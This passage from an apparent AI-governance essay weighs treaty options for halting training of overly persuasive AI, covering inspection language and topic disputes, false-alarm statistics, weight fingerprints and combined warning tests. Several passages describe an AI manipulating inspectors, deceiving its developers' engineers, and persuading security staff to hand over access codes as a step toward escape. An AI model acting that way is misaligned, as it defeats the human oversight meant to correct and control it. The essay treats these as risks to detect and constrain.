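By itself, that is about 1/2,000 of the size at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval. A single advanced chip performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish it in about three hours. Scher and colleagues also propose restrictions on AI research, which could cover this kind of work, but inspectors would have to learn of it from documents or informants because the computing leaves so little trace.

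Persuasive models can also do good, as the experiments on debunking conspiracy theories and raising money for charity showed. This is a good reason not to ban them outright, but a weaker objection to a training halt, because charities and public-health agencies could keep using the models they have.

Governments may be the greatest obstacle. They disagree about what counts as manipulation, and each may see its own messages as public information and a rival's as propaganda. Some would like their own persuasive AI. The participants in London expected governments and companies to invoke national security to escape red lines, arguing that they had to win the race against countries such as China.

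But rival governments do share an interest in keeping AI from manipulating their own officials and the people who supervise it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring and early-warning systems. In 2024, Concordia AI suggested that countries could base red lines on the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments expressed concern about large-scale disinformation. A government that runs disinformation campaigns abroad might sign such a declaration and continue them. It would have less reason to want an AI that could deceive the government's own engineers, so the IDAIS red line on deception is a more promising basis for agreement than a limit on mass persuasion.

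### What inspectors from rival states would have to agree on

If the United States and China agreed to stop training any model that was too persuasive, their inspectors would first have to settle where and in which language to test. A model might score below the limit in English and above it in Mandarin. In Google's study, results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States. Testing only in the developer's own country would leave out the foreigners its government might most want to influence.

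The topics would be just as contentious. Testing political persuasion in China would mean asking Chinese citizens to debate policy with an American model, which Beijing might well refuse to allow. American officials might object to a foreign government trying to change voters' minds, even as an experiment. Both sides could accept less sensitive subjects, such as gifts to a charity or a choice between invented products. But a model's success in selling a food supplement does not reliably predict its effect on a voter or an intelligence officer.

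If the threshold were set as a lead over human experts in persuasion, the states would have to agree on which experts to use. Each government would want strong experts for tests of its own models and weak ones for tests of its rival's. Inspectors could avoid this dispute by comparing every new model with the same older model, but they would then have to agree on how large a lead is dangerous.

Testing in many settings also requires more conversations and raises the chance of a false alarm. Six languages and three topics make 18 separate tests. At 3,600 conversations per test, half of them with a reference model, inspectors would need 64,800 conversations for every model they examined. If a model is exactly at the limit in every setting, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting that it is over, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%.

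The treaty would therefore have to specify whether one result over the limit is enough to trigger a halt. Inspectors could bring the overall risk of a false alarm back to about 5% by requiring much stronger evidence in each test, so that each had only about a 0.3% chance of a false alarm. They would then be more likely to miss a model that was dangerous in one language. Averaging the results would also hide such a model. A government facing a costly halt would argue for the method that cleared its own company, and no one could show from the statistics alone that it was wrong.

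Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models without safeguards, and permission to make them as persuasive as possible. Any government would be reluctant to give a rival's experts this access. Inspectors could work at the developer's site and exchange only text with the model, so that they never handled its weights, but the transcripts would still be sensitive.

The company might present a weaker model for inspection. A cryptographic commitment, one of the tools the participants in London recommended, would make this harder. Before the test, the company computes a short digital fingerprint from the model's weights and gives it to the inspectors. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, so if the inspectors later compute the fingerprint of the model in use and it matches, they know the company has not substituted another. They still don't know whether they found the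 most persuasive prompt, or whether the company will connect the model to a system that writes 16 replies and picks the best.

A model persuasive enough to trigger the treaty could also manipulate the inspectors. As a precaution, recruited participants could talk to the model while the officials who decide on a halt see only the numerical results. Those officials should also avoid asking the same model to summarise the results.

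Monitoring computing power is simpler but still difficult. Scher and colleagues would have the coalition locate advanced chips and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about four years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, but they would still have to find out what the chips were doing. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

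Some of these arrangements could help with persuasion tests. *Article IX* of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides for auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations. An executive council would receive reports based on their findings, with as many secrets as possible left out. The auditors could check which model a company was testing and whether the company had hidden a bad result, but they could not resolve a disagreement between the United States and China about how persuasive a model must be to trigger a halt.

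The states would also need a rule for ending the halt. A company could train its model to argue less forcefully and pass a second test, but someone who stole the weights might undo that training with little effort. If the treaty required the company to remove the underlying ability, the halt might never end, since nobody knows how to remove persuasive skill while leaving a model able to explain things well.

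### Responses short of a halt

Mandatory testing would be much easier to agree on first. Governments could require developers to have an independent body run a standard persuasion trial before they release a leading model and after major changes in post-training. The Future Society describes a proposal in which governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license outside organisations to check that companies met it. A company that failed could lose its licence to operate. The tests would be useful even without an agreed danger level, because they would show whether persuasive ability was growing and how quickly.

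Testing will not achieve much if the company keeps the results to itself. Disclosure rules could require it to publish the average effect, the accuracy of the model's claims and the share of people whose views changed a lot, while giving the transcripts only to vetted researchers. Competitors and foreign governments would learn which model was most persuasive, and some might try to steal it. That risk seems acceptable for general results, because without them the public could not judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate.

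Governments could also limit access to persuasive AI. They might require verified identities for customers who send persuasive messages in bulk, ban hidden persuasion, and keep versions without safeguards inside secure facilities. These measures directly address fraud and election interference, and governments could adopt them without first agreeing on a definition of superhuman persuasion. The experts in London mostly favoured gradual steps like these, through purchasing rules, model laws and existing consumer protection, over waiting for an ambitious treaty. But a company could leave a strict country or threaten to, and a state determined to use persuasive AI could exempt itself.

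Another option is to ban only training that rewards a model for how much it changes people's minds. This would do almost no harm to medicine and science. The ban would be hard to enforce against a small group with a few chips, but large companies keep records and employ people who might report a violation. It would need an exception for safety testers who train persuasive copies of models.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a treaty with stricter rules for riskier AI. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence. Only an international joint laboratory could develop very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed. On current evidence, persuasive chatbots belong at most in the licensed group. A model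 that repeatedly led trained staff to break security rules in realistic tests would be a candidate for the joint laboratory. The ban on development would be justified only for a model that came close to being able to persuade almost anyone.

Persuasion results could also help governments interpret other warning signs. Suppose inspectors think 2% of new models are dangerously misaligned. A persuasion test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 60% of the harmless ones, because most modern models persuade well. A flag from that test alone raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to only about 3%. A test for deceiving overseers flags 60% of dangerous models and 3% of harmless ones, so a flag from it alone raises the chance to about 29%. If both tests flag a model, and their errors are independent, the chance is about 38%.

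A halt at 38% is much easier to defend than one at 3%, and a government could reasonably stop training at 29% without waiting for the persuasion result. The persuasion test would matter more if it measured something rarer, such as getting a company's security staff to hand over dummy access codes. A rule using that test would treat deception or attempted escape as the main reason to stop, and evidence that the model could persuade its guards as a reason to stop sooner.
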